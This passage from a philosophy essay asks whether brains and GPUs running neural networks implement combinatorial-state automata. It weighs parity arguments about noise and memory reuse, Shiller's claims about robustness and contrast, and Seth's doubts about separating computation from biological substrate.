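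A CSA with fixed synaptic strengths in its rules might therefore stop fitting a brain after a few spikes. The strengths have to be components, with rules for how activity changes them. Godfrey-Smith stresses that neurons also change in other ways as they work. We can treat those changes as part of one larger rule too, but the CSA then has to include whatever determines them, and each addition makes it less like an artificial network.

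If synaptic strengths count as components of the state, a person's brain before and after years of learning could implement the same automaton in different states. This is as awkward for the thesis about minds as treating a network's weights as components was. In a language model, the closest thing to a fast synaptic change is the growth of the key-value cache.

Brains and GPUs thus have different difficulties with the test:

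| Condition | Brain | GPU running a network |
|---|---|---|
| Known rules | Nobody has written them down | The program and weights supply them |
| Separate regions | Yes for neurons; shared fluid and overlapping groups cause trouble | Yes for registers and memory cells; activations may need two-stage implementation |
| Lasting regions | Neurons usually last for decades, though their functions may drift | Software reuses memory within and between passes |
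| Discrete values | Spikes roughly, voltages no | Bits |
| Discrete steps | No common clock | Clock ticks |
| Reliable transitions | Many synapses fail more often than not | Very rare errors in working chips |
| Weights | Change within milliseconds to days | Constant during a pass |

### Does parity help the GPU?

Someone might defend the GPU by arguing that if we relax the test so that brains can pass, we must relax it in the same way for GPUs. This is a good reply to anyone who says that brains pass but a GPU fails because of rounding or because other requests in the batch alter the last digits. A neuron's voltage that drifts by a few millivolts independently of its inputs departs further from exact rules than a sum that comes to 256 instead of 257. If brains pass because they approximately follow probabilistic rules, it would be arbitrary to require chips to follow exact rules.

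A GPU, however, rarely needs such a tolerance. It needs one only to count as implementing a network other than the rounded one it runs, such as the real-valued network in the designers' equations.

"Approximate" also means something different for a brain. A GPU approximates equations that the network's designers have already written, whereas a discrete CSA is itself an approximation of the brain. If the CSA predicts spikes badly, researchers will change the CSA rather than treat the mismatch as the brain's error. So noise in brains supports the general idea of approximate implementation, but it doesn't determine how far a GPU may depart from a given set of equations. A deviation that is harmless in a neuron might reverse a network's choice between two tokens.

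The argument from parity is weaker still for location. At the level of neurons, a brain needs no equivalent of a block table or a reused buffer. Someone can therefore require every component to keep its own region, and pass brains but fail GPUs by the same standard. The shared fluid and the diffusing gas don't change this, because we can handle them by adding or combining components, without pointers.

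The parity argument would be stronger if the mind depended on what groups of neurons represent. Drift would then move the important components around the brain, and their regions might overlap at any given moment. Anyone who accepted this in brains would have no principled reason to reject all movement in a GPU. But drift happens over days, while a kernel may reuse a register within microseconds. A critic could therefore still accept slow movement and reject fast movement. The critic would need to explain why speed matters, which is hard if the definition of implementation leaves out how long each step takes.

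Another version of the argument doesn't depend on how our brains work. Imagine a person in whom two neighbouring neurons swap all their connections and functions every night, so that each morning the first does what the second did the day before. I doubt that many people would say this brain had stopped implementing its computation, even though the component for the first neuron's old function is now assigned to a different region. Anyone who agrees that the brain still implements it already accepts some movement of components in brains, even if ordinary neurons stay put. But the example only modestly supports the case for GPUs, because it involves a single orderly exchange. That case still depends on the argument for two-stage implementation, including some restriction that rules out the Number Mapper.

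### Are brains more robust, with clearer parts?

Shiller thinks brains differ from computers in ways that the distinct-region condition doesn't capture. One difference is that brains are more robust. They do many things in parallel, and neurons sometimes fire at random, so making a single neuron fire usually has no significant effect on behaviour. But a program can break if one bit of its instructions changes. It also relies on shared subroutines, and on an operating system that regularly interrupts it and has to return control afterwards.

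The comparison is uneven because an extra spike is more like a changed activation than a changed instruction. Running a language model in another number format slightly changes many activations, but its average accuracy may barely change. The extra spike in London and colleagues' study also disturbs other neurons immediately, but the animal may still behave as before. Brains have fragile parts too, since damage to a small area of the brainstem can leave someone in a coma.

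Shiller is right that one wrong instruction can disrupt every unit in a network, whereas a brain has no single place that stores the rules for all its neurons. But this fragility doesn't violate the strong conditional, because the rules of the register-level CSA also cover damaged programs.

Shiller also argues that brains are more plainly divided into parts than computers are, a property he calls contrast. The parts of a car have high contrast because we can tell them apart by their materials and connections. In a handful of thrown dice, the ones that will land on six have low contrast because we can't pick them out without following the whole throw. Shiller suggests that we can recognize neural circuits by their connections, without seeing them in action. A computer's memory is a large, uniform array of cells, and nothing in a cell marks its contents as a weight, an address or a piece of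 text.

He also compares a brain to an army, since a brain scan reveals something about mental activity just as a satellite image reveals something about what an army is doing. He compares a computer to a corporation. Finding an activation requires tracing a program's pointers, much as finding out what a corporation owes requires paperwork from many places.

How much this favours brains depends on what we compare. Neurons and memory cells are both easy to tell apart, but a map of them wouldn't show which neurons stand for a corner of a mouse's cage or which memory cells hold h1. If the mind depends on the pattern among neurons, we should compare neurons with activations, and Shiller's contrast holds. If it depends on representations, we have to observe both the brain and the GPU in action to find them.

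Shiller doesn't claim that brains satisfy all his constraints. Since we don't know how to divide a brain into the parts that matter, he thinks the parts in the most relevant division might occupy regions that are disconnected, overlap, or can't be located independently. He takes this as a reason to be cautious about the constraints, which is sensible because we are more certain that people are conscious than that any of these constraints is right.

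### Can we separate what a brain does from what it is made of?

Seth objects that a brain may not have any computation that we could describe apart from its material. In a conventional computer, programmers can write software without thinking about the transistors. Seth thinks that brains may have no such division between "mindware" and "wetware", and that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to separate what they do from what they are.

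One of his examples is a finding that some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If so, a neuron's firing depends partly on its metabolism, so a silicon replacement would have to imitate the metabolism to fire at the right times. Another example is nitric oxide, which a replacement would have to detect at a vast number of places. Following Rosa Cao, Seth argues that evolution has produced many such dependencies, because there was no selection pressure to keep a cell's signalling separate from its upkeep.

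Seth also considers energy. Computers use energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, which allows the same program to run on many machines. Geoffrey Hinton has called the alternative mortal computation, because it can't outlive the particular hardware it runs on. Seth suggests that brains use too little energy for constant error correction, so if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal. This seems to show less than he thinks. A computation that tolerates errors needs less correction, and averaging over many unreliable neurons is one way to tolerate them. Such a computation might run on other hardware with similar statistics, even if that hardware couldn't reproduce every spike.

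Silicon doesn't always provide a clean separation either. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used artificial selection to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on the position of their parts relative to the power supply. Others worked only at certain room temperatures, so Thompson tried selecting circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. A description in 0s and 1s alone would have missed what made these circuits work. Ordinary GPUs avoid such effects because engineers design and test them to do so.

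Within the combinatorial-state test, Seth's worry is about whether a level of description is causally closed, meaning that finer detail makes no further difference to what happens at that level. The bits in a GPU are closed because the exact voltage behind a 1 doesn't matter. But if two neurons have the same voltage and inputs, and the one with less energy in reserve fires later, then voltages and inputs aren't closed, and a CSA with only those components omits something that affects when neurons fire. We could add a component for the energy supply, and then perhaps for whatever affects it. Seth mentions recent measures of closure that could help determine when to stop adding components.

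If it stops at some level above single molecules, brains implement a CSA with probabilistic rules at that level, and another material could in principle implement it too. Seth's examples would then show that the CSA is larger than a network of simple neurons. If it never stops above the molecules, brains would have a molecular CSA at best, and hardly anything other than a brain could share it. Seth says his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it. They give no reason to doubt that a GPU implements an artificial network, whose rules include neither metabolism nor nitric oxide. But they weaken the inference that, because a brain has a mind, anything that implements a network loosely modelled on a brain has a mind too.
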